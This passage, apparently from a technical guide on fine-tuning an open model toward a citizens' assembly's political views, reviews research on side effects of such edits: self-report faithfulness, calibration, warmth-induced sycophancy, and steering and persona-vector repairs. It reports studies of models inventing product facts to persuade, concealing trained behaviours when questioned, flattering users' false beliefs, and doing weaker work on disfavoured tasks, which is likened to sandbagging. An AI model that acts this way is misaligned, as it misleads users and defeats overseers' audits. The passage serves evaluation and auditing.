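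The paper's best-known figures are relative increases. For example, the 188.6% increase in disinformation on social media is Qwen's rise from 1.66% to 4.79%. Some of the figures also combine results that don't belong together. The abstract pairs a 4.9% gain in votes for Llama with a 22.3% increase in disinformation for Qwen. With text feedback, Llama's vote share was 4.9 points above an even split, and its disinformation rose by 1.3 points, or 26%.

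Many of the changes are also small in absolute terms. The number of Llama's pitches that misrepresented the product rose from about 23 in 1,024 to about 27. With samples of this size, chance alone could move a rate near 5% by almost 2 points. Only the two changes in social media disinformation are clearly larger than chance would explain, and they go in opposite directions. El and Zou found that their results were stable when GPT-4o scored the messages three times, but this measures the judge's consistency, not the chance variation in which messages the model wrote. The best evidence for a pattern is that nine of the ten rates rose.

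In one example of what the training taught, the original model's pitch for a watch case left out the material, while the model trained with text feedback called it soft, flexible silicone, which the product description never mentions. The simulated buyers had no way to check this. Like the simulated buyers, people preferred the trained Llama's pitches, choosing them over the original's in 520 of 925 comparisons.

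The assembly edit had a simulated audience too, but it rewarded agreement with votes rather than persuasive writing, so it gave the model no obvious reason to invent facts. That risk would grow if the department later tuned the same model on citizens' ratings of its answers. OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update also included a reward based on users' ratings.

### A test of self-report

People will ask an edited model where it stands, and some will rely on the reply. Checking it means comparing the reply with the model's choices. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, use a design that a team can adapt:

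1. Ask for the value. In a fresh conversation, ask the model to rate how strongly it favours an outcome, from −100 to 100. Atkinson and colleagues average 24 such reports. Record refusals and replies such as "I have no opinions" separately.
2. Elicit the choices in other conversations, so that the model can't infer its preferences from its earlier answers. For the assembly edit, these are the usual forced choices in both orders, with a utility model fitted to them.
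3. Compare the ratings with the utilities, over all outcomes and for the targeted ones alone.
4. Do the same with the unedited model and with the control trained on neutral questions.

The comparison has to include the change as well as the final state. In the invented example below, the edit reverses the model's preference between a carbon tax and a cut in petrol duty, but its ratings stay the same.

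| Outcome | Utility, before → after | Model's own rating, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon tax | 1.2 → 0.0 | 60 → 60 |
| Cut in petrol duty | −0.8 → 0.4 | −40 → −40 |
| New rail line | 0.5 → 0.5 | 30 → 30 |
| Poverty falls by 10% | 2.0 → 2.0 | 90 → 90 |

After the edit, the model's ratings are wrong for the only two preferences that changed. The correlation between ratings and utilities can hide this error. It falls from almost 1 to 0.53, which might still be taken for fair self-knowledge, and it would hardly fall at all if the test included hundreds of unchanged outcomes. Comparing the changes in the ratings with the changes in the utilities reveals the error, because the utilities moved and the ratings did not.

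A model that denies having preferences about taxes may mean that it has no feelings about them, which nobody can disprove. Questions about conduct are better, such as which of two policies the model would pick if it had to, or how many times out of 20 it would pick each one. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, include a more direct question, in which they tell the model that they have fine-tuned it to behave in a particular way and ask which way. The unedited model should answer this question too, because if both models give the same reply, the edited model was guessing.

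### Do fine-tuned models know what changed?

*Tell Me About Yourself*, a 2025 paper by Betley and colleagues, is the best-known evidence that models can describe behaviour they learned in training. Models fine-tuned on examples of a behaviour, without any description of it, could then describe it. Bozoukov and colleagues repeated three of the experiments on open models, training one to prefer risky gambles, another to write insecure code, and a third to steer a conversation until the other person said a particular word.

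After training, the risk-taking model described itself accurately in all of its test answers and the insecure-code model in 85%. In the word game, the rates were 66% for one target word and 56% for another. The researchers produced these results with a very small, simple change to a single layer. Adding one fixed direction to the activations worked about as well. The directions for risk-taking and insecure code were unrelated, so a model that describes one trained behaviour correctly may still be wrong about another.

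The success of a single direction also suggests an explanation that doesn't involve self-knowledge. A push toward everything connected with risk would make a model choose the risky gamble and also answer "risk" when asked which it prefers, so its self-description would be accurate without the model having consulted anything about itself. This is hard to distinguish from self-knowledge with a yes-or-no question about one trait.

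Plunkett and colleagues trained models to choose products on behalf of fictional characters, with random weights for how much each character liked each feature. They then asked the models how heavily they had weighted each feature. According to *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), a review of claims that models can introspect, the reports of two fine-tuned models correlate with the weights behind their choices at 0.54 and 0.50. Models without the training couldn't guess the weights (0.10 and −0.01), so common sense doesn't explain the result. Further training on examples of accurate self-report raised the correlations to 0.74 and 0.75 and improved the models' reports about preferences the researchers hadn't trained. It is unclear whether the models observe their own decisions or only stored a fact about themselves during training.

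Atkinson and colleagues followed the same task through training and measured two correlations:

$$\text{decision performance}=\operatorname{corr}(\hat p,p)\qquad \text{faithfulness}=\operatorname{corr}(\hat p,\tilde p)$$

Here p is the set of weights the researchers wanted the model to learn, p̂ the weights that best explain its choices, and p̃ the weights it reports. They trained Qwen3-32B on 100 characters, using only choices and no self-reports. The model's choices changed early, but it described them accurately only much later. After 1,000 steps its decision performance was 0.82 and its faithfulness 0.25. By step 3,000 they were 0.92 and 0.83.

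Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters all learned to choose well, with decision performance of about 0.9, but only the largest began to describe its new preferences. The 4- and 8-billion versions ended with negative faithfulness, meaning that their reports tended to contradict their actual preferences. In a second family, Gemma-4, strong self-report also appeared only at 31 billion parameters. These results suggest that an 8-billion-parameter Llama may not reliably report its preferences after they are edited. Such a mismatch doesn't have to involve deceit.

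The layers in which training stores the new preference may be part of the reason. Atkinson and colleagues removed the trained changes layer by layer and found that the faithful version of the 32B model depended on earlier layers than the unfaithful one. In a 14B model that normally failed to describe itself, training only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers produced much better self-reports. They suggest that the parts of a model that put things into words can use a preference only if it is stored early enough. The assembly edit froze only the final layer, so it did nothing to encourage early storage.

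The results also depended on whether the model reasoned before answering. When the 32B model did, its faithfulness stayed fairly high throughout training. A team should therefore test self-reports in the setting its users will have.

Even good self-reports may contain little information about the particular model that makes them. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that models' self-descriptions are stable, agree across models, and predict other models' behaviour nearly as well as the reporting model's own. This suggests that the models share a picture of how AI assistants behave, learned from text about them. The self-descriptions also understated harmful behaviour compared with answers to the same question about a generic agent. One check is whether the edited Llama's ratings predict its own choices better than they predict the original Llama's choices. If they don't, the edited model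 hasn't described the edit.

Training can improve a model's knowledge of its own behaviour, but it may also change that behaviour. *Looking Inward* (2024) reports that models trained to predict their own behaviour did so better than other models trained on the same data, and that they adjusted their predictions when their behaviour changed. In *Strangers to Themselves*, however, training four models on records of their own behaviour also changed that behaviour, so an accurate prediction could describe the model as it was before the training. The team therefore has to elicit the model's choices again after any such training.

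Nobody seems to have published a test of this kind for a model edited toward a group's political views. The experiments above concern gambles, code, and the tastes of fictional characters, each defined by a few numbers. Much more has been written about what people, parties and AI assistants think of taxes and immigration, so a model has more existing answers it could repeat instead of reporting its own views. Its reports could therefore be less accurate than the experiments suggest.

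### How an edit can teach a model to deny its views

The simplest reason an edited model might falsely deny its new preferences is that its self-reports change later than its choices. An edit that trains only on choices, as the assembly edit did, may leave the model acting on new preferences while still describing its old ones, or those of a typical assistant. The assembly edit's safeguard could have widened this gap if the general instructions it covered included questions about the model's opinions, because training would then have kept those answers the same while changing the votes.

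An edit can also change what a model says about its views without changing the choices it makes. Suppose a company wants a neutral model and fine-tunes it with DPO on 2,000 questions such as "Which party do you support?", always marking "I don't take sides" as the better answer. This makes that sentence more likely, but the training includes no choices between policies, so nothing in it rewards the model for choosing more evenly. A model that preferred one party's policies in nine cases out of ten could go on doing so. It would then deny a leaning it still acts on, and the edit would pass a test that relied on direct questions. This example is invented, but developers do train models to decline to give opinions. To avoid the problem, developers can train on the choices as well and judge the result by them.

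A model that is reluctant to talk about itself can look like one that is unable to report its own states. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that some older Claude models were unwilling to do exercises about their internal states, and that versions trained to avoid refusals did better. An edit that makes a model more cautious may therefore lower its self-report score without changing what it is able to report. This is another reason to count refusals separately from wrong answers.

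Researchers have also deliberately fine-tuned models to have a hidden behaviour and not confess it when asked. AuditBench combines a set of these models with an automated investigator that tries to find the behaviour. When Herbster and colleagues gave the investigator their honesty steering as a tool, it uncovered the behaviour in 80% to 90% of attempts, compared with about 40% with an earlier honesty-steering tool on the same models. A team with access to the weights could similarly ask an edited model about its views with and without steering toward honesty. If the answers differ, the unsteered ones deserve less trust, although steering may also change the views it is supposed to reveal.

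A second approach is to train a separate reporter. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes an add-on called an introspection adapter. Researchers fine-tune many copies of one model, each with a known change, and train a single set of extra weights that makes any of the copies answer questions about how its training changed it. They then attach these weights to a copy that wasn't used to train them. Such adapters can report changes that didn't happen, and earlier researchers added a round of DPO to reduce this. For a department with one edited Llama, fine-tuning dozens more models to train a reporter is a lot of work, and the answers would still need checking against the model's choices.

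## Checking capabilities and calibration

Capability tests are the easiest check to run on an edited model, because the questions and answer keys already exist. The usual ones are MMLU, a broad multiple-choice knowledge test, and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Both are good at detecting severe damage, since scores will drop by several points if an edit has disrupted much of what the model knows or its ability to do multi-step arithmetic.

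Unchanged scores show only that the model can still answer neutral exam questions. Arora and colleagues' value training and nearly all of Graham and colleagues' ideological fine-tunes changed other behaviour but hardly moved such scores. An edit can even lower a model's factual accuracy while barely changing the standard scores.

### Training models to be warm

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested whether changing a model's tone affects its accuracy. They had GPT-4o rewrite ChatGPT's 3,667 replies in 1,617 real conversations with people so that the replies sounded warmer. The instructions, which appear in the 2025 preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, were to keep every fact unchanged and to validate the user's feelings. They then fine-tuned five models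 on the rewritten conversations: Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (the model in the assembly edit), Mistral-Small, Qwen-2.5-32B, Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-4o. The data contains no choices between outcomes, so this isn't strictly a preference edit, but it is similar in that it uses a short round of fine-tuning to change one trait that a developer might consider harmless.

The tests used 500 questions each from TriviaQA (general knowledge), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and MedQA (medical exam questions, reworded as if the user were asking about a relative), plus 125 prompts about conspiracy theories. The models answered in free text and GPT-4o marked the answers. The original models got between 4% and 35% wrong, depending on the task. Warmth training raised the error rate by 8.6 points on MedQA, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on the conspiracy prompts and 4.9 on TriviaQA. After controlling for task and model,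 the average rise was 7.4 points. The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which is higher than any of these averages, so that range presumably describes particular models and conditions.

Ibrahim and colleagues also added to each question a sentence in which the user mentions a feeling, a relationship with the model or what is at stake. In half of the conditions, the user also says they believe a wrong answer. The table shows how many more errors the warm models made than the originals.

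| What the user adds to the question | Extra errors by the warm models, points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Deference toward the model | 5.2 |
| High or low stakes | 7.4 |
| An emotion (happiness, sadness or anger) | 8.9 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The last two rows come from a separate analysis, in which the gap on plain questions was 6.8 points. False beliefs made the original models less accurate too, so the table shows only what warmth training added. In one example, a user who feels down says the Earth is flat. The original model corrects the user, but the warm model agrees.

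The warm models scored about as well as the originals on MMLU and GSM8K, except that Llama-3.1-8B lost 8.6 points on MMLU. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. A developer who ran only these three tests would have had no reason to hold back four of the five models.

Several controls suggest that the warmth caused the rise in errors. The warm models wrote shorter answers, but adjusting for length only reduced the average rise from 7.4 points to 7.0. When Ibrahim and colleagues fine-tuned three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style, the change in error rates ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall, so fine-tuning alone doesn't explain the result. Asking for warmth in the system prompt had a similar but smaller and less consistent effect.

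It is less clear why the standard benchmarks missed the problem. It may be partly because they contain no user whose feelings or beliefs the model could accommodate. But errors also rose on plain trivia questions, so this can't be the whole explanation. The answer format may also matter, since a multiple-choice letter can't convey a warm tone and the maths test asks for worked steps.

The assembly edit could have the opposite pattern because it trained Llama on one-letter answers. MMLU uses the same format, so any damage might appear there first. A learned preference for "A", like the preference for option numbers that Liu and colleagues found, would lower accuracy on questions whose right answer is "B". Running MMLU with the options in several orders would distinguish this bias from lost knowledge. Mazeika and colleagues gave no benchmark scores for the edited Llama. In the warmth study,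 the same 8-billion-parameter Llama was the only model that lost general knowledge.

### Effort

A model could also keep its abilities but not use them fully on tasks that conflict with its new preferences. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* tested a simple version of this idea by asking whether models perform better when an outcome they prefer depends on the result.

The researchers fitted utilities for seven models over outcomes involving religions, animal species, countries and policies. They told each model that it was entering a writing competition and that a sponsor would fund an outcome if its text won. The tasks were essays, grant abstracts, technical incident reports and translations from Chinese. For each task, the model wrote two texts, one with an outcome from the top third of its own ranking at stake and one with an outcome from the bottom third. Three judge models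 compared the texts without knowing which outcome was at stake for each. The table shows how often the version named first won, excluding ties, so 50% means no effect.

| Comparison | Win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against dispreferred outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Added plea for maximum effort against none | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
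| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

The models' own preferences made no detectable difference, even when the gaps in utility were larger. On LiveCodeBench, an objectively marked coding test, the models solved 57.7% of problems with a preferred outcome at stake, 59.5% with a dispreferred one and 57.3% with none. The 76.8% win rate shows that the models could write better and that the judges could tell.

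Harmful outcomes did affect the work. The researchers picked outcomes that developers had probably trained the models to oppose, and removed outright refusals before judging. The remaining texts won only 40.5% of comparisons, and 29.9% for grant abstracts. In three of the four tasks they were also shorter, by 15 to 25 words on average. The researchers compare this to sandbagging (deliberately underperforming), but it could also be a mild form of refusal. The comparison prompt mentioned no sponsor, so harm was not the only difference between the two prompts.

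The study used unedited models, so applying its results to edited ones takes some guesswork. Moving an outcome up or down a model's ranking probably won't change how well the model works when that outcome is at stake. An edit might still change which requests a model treats as objectionable, and the harmful-outcome result suggests that the model could then do worse work on those requests. If Llama learned from the assembly's votes to treat a carbon tax as objectionable, a minister who asked for a briefing in favour of one could get a less thorough document, and no general benchmark would show it.

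A suitable test would have the original and edited models write the cases for a carbon tax and for a cut in petrol duty, with blind judges comparing the two models on each. If the edited model loses on both, its writing has got worse in general. If it loses only on the tax, the edit has probably affected its work on one side of the argument. Detecting a win rate as low as 40.5% with 80% power takes about 215 decided pairs. The judges in the study declared ties on more than half of the pairs that compared preferred and dispreferred outcomes, so a team should plan for about 470 pairs in total. The team should also include the plea for effort as a positive control, because judges who can't detect its effect, which appeared in 25 of the study's 28 combinations of model and task, won't detect a subtler one.

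### Willingness to answer

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, found that training can make a model withhold answers it knows. They fine-tuned models on about 340 short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. GPT-4o wrote each set of reactions from the viewpoint of someone with a particular belief about themselves, such as that they are incapable or that they are capable. The data contained no factual questions.

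The researchers then asked factual questions and offered "I don't know" as an option. In versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, the "incapable" models chose it 7 to 16 percentage points more often than the "capable" ones. Without that option, the two kinds of model answered about the same number of questions correctly. On questions that both got right without it, the "incapable" models chose "I don't know" 2.7 to 5.6 times as often when it was offered. These results compare two trained models, so they don't show how far either moved from the original.

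MMLU would miss this kind of change because it normally forces an answer. Scoring matters in open-ended tests too. Ibrahim and colleagues excluded answers in which the model said it couldn't answer, except on the conspiracy prompts, where they counted a refusal as correct. Under that rule, a model that starts saying "I don't know" to hard questions would seem more accurate. The assembly edit is more likely to make the model say "I don't know" less often, because its training rewards choosing an option and never rewards admitting ignorance.

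### How to measure calibration

A team can measure calibration by asking the model to state its confidence in each answer as a percentage and comparing those percentages with its accuracy. Most studies instead use the probability the model assigns to its answer, which is easier to collect but which users rarely see.

The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). The evaluator sorts N answers into M groups, or bins, by confidence, and calculates:

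$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

Here |B_m| is the number of answers in bin m, acc is the share of them that are correct, and conf is their average confidence. An ECE of 0 means confidence matches accuracy in every bin.

In an invented example, a model answers 100 questions before and after an edit and gives the same answers both times.

| Group | Correct | Confidence before | Confidence after |
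|---|---|---|---|
| 50 harder questions | 30 (60%) | 60% | 80% |
| 50 easier questions | 45 (90%) | 90% | 98% |

Accuracy is 75% before and after the edit, but the ECE rises from 0 to 0.14 (0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.08). Suppose the department sends every answer with less than 70% confidence to staff for checking. Before the edit, staff would check all 50 harder questions, which include 20 of the 25 errors. After the edit, they would check none, and all 25 errors would reach the public.

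Expected calibration error (ECE) can be 0 even when a model's confidence is useless for deciding which answers to check. This would happen if the model gave 75% confidence to every answer and got 75% of them right. It therefore helps to also count wrong answers above a fixed level of confidence. ECE is also never negative, so chance alone pushes it above zero. With 1,000 questions in 11 bins, a perfectly calibrated model would typically score about 0.04. The original and edited models should answer the same questions, with the same bins, and a null test will show how much the ECE varies without an edit.

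### Calibration after preference training

There is a good theoretical reason to expect DPO to make models overconfident. For each pair of answers, DPO minimises:

$$-\log\sigma(\beta\Delta)$$

Δ is how much more strongly the trained model favours the preferred answer over the rejected one than the original model did, β is a constant, and σ is a function that rises from 0 to 1 as Δ grows. The loss keeps falling however large Δ becomes, so training always rewards a wider gap. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) argues that DPO pushes a model's probabilities toward overconfidence because it teaches the model which answer is preferred, not how likely each answer is.

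The loss in the assembly edit has less of this problem. It trains the model to match how divided the simulated citizens were, so only unanimous votes push it toward certainty. It is unclear whether this would carry over to factual questions, and training on divided votes could even make the model underconfident about facts.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, measured calibration on 22,267 factual questions. They defined a model's confidence as the average probability of the words in its answer, and counted wrong answers with at least 95% confidence as confident errors. In one such error, Mistral-7B-Instruct named Guillermo del Toro as the director of *Star Wars* with 99% confidence. They also tested a series of models built on Llama-3.1-8B, with public weights from each stage of training.

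| Stage | Confident and correct | Confident and wrong | Share of confident answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 6.49% | 0.28% | 4% |
| After instruction training | 13.25% | 1.16% | 8% |
| After DPO | 21.29% | 2.79% | 12% |
| After reinforcement learning | 24.62% | 3.83% | 13% |

The last column, calculated from the two before it, is the most useful. Confident errors become more common partly because the model becomes more confident in all its answers, including correct ones. But its confidence also becomes less reliable at each stage. These results come from full training runs, which are much larger than a typical preference edit.

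A closer comparison comes from Huang and colleagues, who ran DPO with 3,000 preference pairs on Mistral-7B-Instruct, an already instruction-tuned model. One pass through the data raised the ECE from 0.357 to 0.378, lowered accuracy from 47.8% to 47.1%, and raised the number of confident errors from 1,615 to 1,641. The rise in confident errors is tiny, and much of it could be noise, since the paper elsewhere gives 1,630 for what seems to be the same setup. After ten passes, accuracy was 42.9% and there were 2,138 confident errors, about a third more than at the start.

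The standard benchmarks showed little sign of this. After ten passes, MMLU fell by less than a point, from 62.69% to 61.76%, and the scores on GSM8K and a science test didn't change at all. It is odd for scores to match to two decimal places after so much training, so those two results need repeating. Even so, the MMLU drop is small enough to dismiss next to the loss of nearly five points on factual questions.

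*Forward versus Backward* (2026) found that its models were more accurate after DPO but worse at recognising their mistakes. When checking its work, the original model flagged 67.8% of its errors, while the trained models flagged about 45%.

Some studies find damage, but *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (Sahoo, 2026) found no collapse, despite its title. The study used reinforcement learning to reward Qwen3-8B for agreeing with planted wrong answers, then tested it on 1,000 MMLU questions. Expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.097 to 0.103, which could easily be chance (p = 0.38), and accuracy went from 55.6% to 54.9%. A control trained on correct trivia answers had an ECE of 0.099.

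The result is only mildly reassuring. The 95% intervals were about 0.05 wide, so the test could have missed a moderate change. The original model also often resisted the planted answers, which may have left little for the training to reinforce. Finally, the training rewarded confident-sounding language, but the test used only the probabilities of the options A to D, so a model that had learned to sound surer in its written answers could have passed.

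No one seems to have published measurements of calibration before and after training a model on a persona or a group's values. The nearest evidence on personality comes from prompting models, not training them. *Judging with Personality and Confidence* (2026) found that the effect of a prompted personality on calibration varied by model. The larger models tended to be overconfident, while Llama-3-8B often lacked confidence in correct answers, so a result for one model is a poor guide to another.

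Studies of value edits usually measure only accuracy. Ibrahim and colleagues did so for warmth, Arora and colleagues for their 15 values, and Graham and colleagues for political slant. Wu and colleagues came closer to measuring calibration because they also measured confidence. Confidence depended on whether the trained belief was positive or negative, while factual accuracy in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-E4B differed by at most 2.5 points. If confidence changes and accuracy doesn't, calibration has either improved or worsened.

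### A minimal test set

The original model, the edited one and the control trained on neutral questions should all take these tests.

| Test | Reason to include it |
|---|---|
| MMLU with the options in several orders, and GSM8K | Detects gross damage, which is a real risk for an 8-billion-parameter model, and separates lost knowledge from a learned preference for a letter |
| 500 questions from TriviaQA and TruthfulQA, answered in free text | Warmth training raised errors on these while most benchmark scores held |
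| The same questions with a sad remark, a false belief, or both | The gap between warm and original models was widest here |
| The same questions with "I don't know" as an accepted answer | Separates lost knowledge from reluctance to answer |
| Facts about the edited policies, with false beliefs from the left and from the right | Shows whether the model now corrects only one side |
| Writing tasks for and against the edited policies | Shows whether the quality of its work depends on the position it has to argue |
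| ECE and confident errors on plain factual questions, using both probabilities and stated percentages | Accuracy can stay the same while confidence becomes misleading |
| A coding test, if anyone will use the model to write code | Maths and trivia scores say little about it |

About 500 questions are enough to detect a rise in errors from 20% to 27.4%, the average effect of warmth training. Asking three models four versions of each question (plain, sad, with a false belief, and sad with a false belief) produces 6,000 answers. Confident errors are rarer, so they need a larger test. Detecting the rise that Huang and colleagues found after ten passes of DPO takes about 2,200 questions, but each needs only one short answer.

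## Choosing how to edit and repairing side effects

A team that finds a side effect can edit the model differently or repair the edited model. The choice of method comes first, because some methods disturb much more of the model than others.

### Prompts, fine-tuning and weight edits

*Model Editing as a Double-Edged Sword* compares these options for changing the ethical behaviour of AI agents. Its main weight edit, ROME, finds the weights most responsible for one response and rewrites them. Its fine-tuning changes only selected layers. Its prompt method states the desired behaviour in the conversation without changing the weights. In one test scenario, a student can either credit teammates for a group project or exaggerate their own part. The researchers pushed models toward the good action and, in separate runs, toward the bad one.

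Both ways of changing the weights were highly effective in the edited scenario and hardly affected capabilities. On Llama-3-8B, scores on two knowledge tests, a maths test and a test of reasoning about sentences changed by at most 1.2 points. The maths score was 99.6% before any edit, which is suspiciously high for a model of that size, so that test may be too easy to reveal damage.

A single edit also changed the models' moral choices in other scenarios, for better or worse depending on the direction of the edit. Judgments about justice and virtue shifted most, while those about duty were more stable. Prompting generally caused a smaller shift but was less reliable at producing the intended behaviour. A team that wants to change only a model's views on public spending would count the wider shift as a side effect.

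Steering doesn't look safer than prompting. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 methods for making the answers of two small open Google models express a given concept. It measured side effects on fluency, knowledge, maths, refusals, social bias and truthfulness. No steering method expressed the concept more strongly than a good prompt without causing more side effects overall. Side effects generally grew with steering strength. With prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, steering often still worked, but the answers became less fluent and less relevant.

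Expressing a concept isn't the same as holding a preference, so the ranking could differ for preference edits. Mazeika and colleagues mention methods that edit a model's internal representations as a possible next step for the assembly edit, but these results are a reason not to expect fewer side effects from such methods. Safe steering directions are also hard to pick by inspection. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured how steering each of 67 behaviours affected the others. The similarity between two directions explained at most 23% of the effect, so a direction that looks unrelated to refusals may still change them.

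A system prompt is therefore a sensible first attempt, since it leaves the weights alone and the team can withdraw it. But it takes up space in every conversation, and anyone who runs an open model can delete it. It would also have to summarise the assembly's views, because thousands of vote shares won't fit in a usable prompt. The character-training results showed that a prompted model is a poor guide to the side effects of training. Edits like ROME suit a handful of responses, not 10,196 questions, which leaves fine-tuning for the assembly edit.

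### Mixing in ordinary data

Training only on narrow data rarely produces a narrow change, because a broad one is easier for a model to learn. The usual remedy is to mix in ordinary examples, which halved the drift of Graham and colleagues' left-leaning model.

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found that a fine-tuned model's activations can reveal the subject of its training even on unrelated text. They ran original and fine-tuned models on random web text and averaged the difference in their activations over the first five tokens. When they added this difference to the activations of a model trained on risky financial advice, the model responded to a request for a joke about a barista with a pitch for high-growth stocks. An AI agent given these differences identified the broad subject of the training for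 91% of 33 models, compared with 39% for an agent that could only question the models, up to 50 times.

Minder and colleagues think overfitting causes the trace. When every training example shares a subject, a model can lower its error by keeping that subject active all the time. As this account implies, removing the trace made the models worse at predicting their training data. It also made two of the three models tested better at predicting ordinary text. Broad chat training left little or no trace. They conclude that narrowly trained models may be unrealistic stand-ins for models with ordinary, varied training.

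Most of the evidence on broad misalignment comes from such narrowly trained models, so it may overstate the effects of a commercial developer's more varied training. It probably applies better to the assembly edit, which is also narrow. All the edit's questions share one format, and only the penalty on activation changes for general instructions counteracted this narrowness.

Minder and colleagues then mixed web text into 40,000 training examples. Adding one web text for every ten examples was enough to weaken the traces substantially. In the smallest Llama they tested, with 1 billion parameters, that ratio removed the traces but also made the model learn the intended material less well. A team that mixes in ordinary data should therefore measure agreement with the assembly again.

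Mixing in ordinary data can also hide a problem. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 recipes, of which 20% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were normal. The model gave no misaligned answers to the usual general questions. But when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none for a road trip. In another test, 20% of the training data was insecure code and the rest was ordinary chat. Fewer than 0.4% of answers were misaligned, but this rose to 22.3% when a system prompt asked for answers in the form of Python code.

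### Removing examples that pull the wrong way

Some training examples do much more damage than others. *Concept Influence* (2026) ranks examples by their estimated influence on traits such as evil and sycophancy, then retrains without the highest-ranked ones to check the ranking. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, found that filtering examples by influence scores could substantially weaken or strengthen broad misalignment. The scores worked best on the model that produced them. A simpler score, based on how harmful each example looks, also found examples with large effects, so a team that can't compute influence can start with that score.

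Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, tried to predict before any training whether a dataset would cause a given failure. Frontier models asked directly did little better than chance. A system that combined a model's reading of the data with past failure rates was right 69.7% of the time on a balanced test. When Chen and colleagues used the system's signals to drop examples from UltraChat, a real training set, the resulting models usually did better on multiple-choice tests of misalignment. In open-ended conversations, they did little better than models trained on all the data.

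Filtering is a particular problem for the assembly edit because each example is a vote. If the team drops the questions that make the model harsher toward immigrants, for example, it also changes whose views the model learns. The team should publish the questions it removed and its reason for removing each one.

### Persona vectors

A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a trait. Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced the method in 2025. As Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) describe it in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, a team extracts the vector like this:

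1. Write a set of questions and two system prompts, one asking for the trait (such as "evil") and one asking for its opposite ("helpful").
2. Have the model answer every question under both prompts. Another model judges the answers, and the team keeps only the questions on which the prompts had the intended effect.
3. Average the activations over the words of each answer, at a chosen layer.
4. Subtract the helpful average from the evil one for each question, and average these differences over all questions.

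$$e=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(h_+(q_i)-h_-(q_i)\big)$$

Here h₊ and h₋ are the average activations under the evil and helpful prompts, and N is the number of questions kept.

The same vector can screen training data. For each question q, the team takes the average activations for the answer a in the dataset and for the answer a₀ that the unedited model would have given. The difference along the vector estimates how hard the example pulls toward the trait:

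$$\text{pull}=\big(h(q,a)-h(q,a_0)\big)\cdot\frac{e}{\lVert e\rVert}$$

The team can then review or drop the examples with the highest scores, or compare whole datasets by their average scores. This probably works less well for the assembly data than for written advice, because an answer of "A" or "B" gives the method only one token to average. Scoring a short written justification for each vote might work better, although the team would have to generate those justifications.

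In preventative steering, the developer adds the vector to the model's activations during training and removes it before use. In an invented example, an unedited model is at 1 on the sycophancy direction, and the training answers look as if a model at 4 wrote them. Ordinary fine-tuning would change the weights until the model reached 4. If the developer adds 3 to the activations throughout training, the model is already at 4, so training doesn't push the weights in that direction. When the developer removes the 3, the model is back at 1.

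In *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, Chen and Arditi (2025) compared this with steering a finished model. They taught Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 1,000 facts from after its training cutoff, which raised its accuracy on them from 6% to 93% but also led it to make up facts more often. Both kinds of steering could bring this back to its original level. Steering afterwards cut accuracy on the new facts to 37% and substantially lowered the MMLU score, while preventative steering left accuracy at 79% and MMLU almost unchanged.

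The method can overshoot when the data is clean. In the invented example, if the training answers had a sycophancy level of 1, the added 3 would make the model more sycophantic than its data, and training would push the weights down until the finished model was at −2. Chen and Arditi saw something similar when training on correct medical answers. Scores for sycophancy and invention fell to about zero, below those of a model trained without steering. A model with no tendency to agree might also be needlessly contrary, but they measured only the traits and MMLU.

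In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) show what those measures leave out. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and two Qwen models on data that teaches a trait, while steering against the trait with increasing strength. MMLU and coherence held steady. But with the vector for invention, the success rate of harmful requests from HarmBench fell from 61% to 22% on Llama and from 72% to 4% on the smaller Qwen. The trait itself remained at 70% or more on every model, possibly because they steered a single layer, while Chen and Arditi steered all layers.

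With the sycophancy vector, the changes were smaller and the two benchmarks gave conflicting results. On Llama, success on HarmBench rose from 8.2% to 11.9%, while compliance with a second set of unsafe requests fell from 8.5% to about 6.5%. On the larger Qwen, compliance with the second set rose from 42% to 59%. Each result is from a single run, so the small differences may be noise. Tang and colleagues didn't report refusals of harmless requests, so some of the apparent safety gain from the other vector could be over-refusal.

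A team also has to choose the trait with care. For the assembly edit, a vector for contempt toward political opponents would be reasonable, but a vector for conservatism would work against the edit, which is meant to move a left-leaning model toward the middle.

### Inoculation prompting

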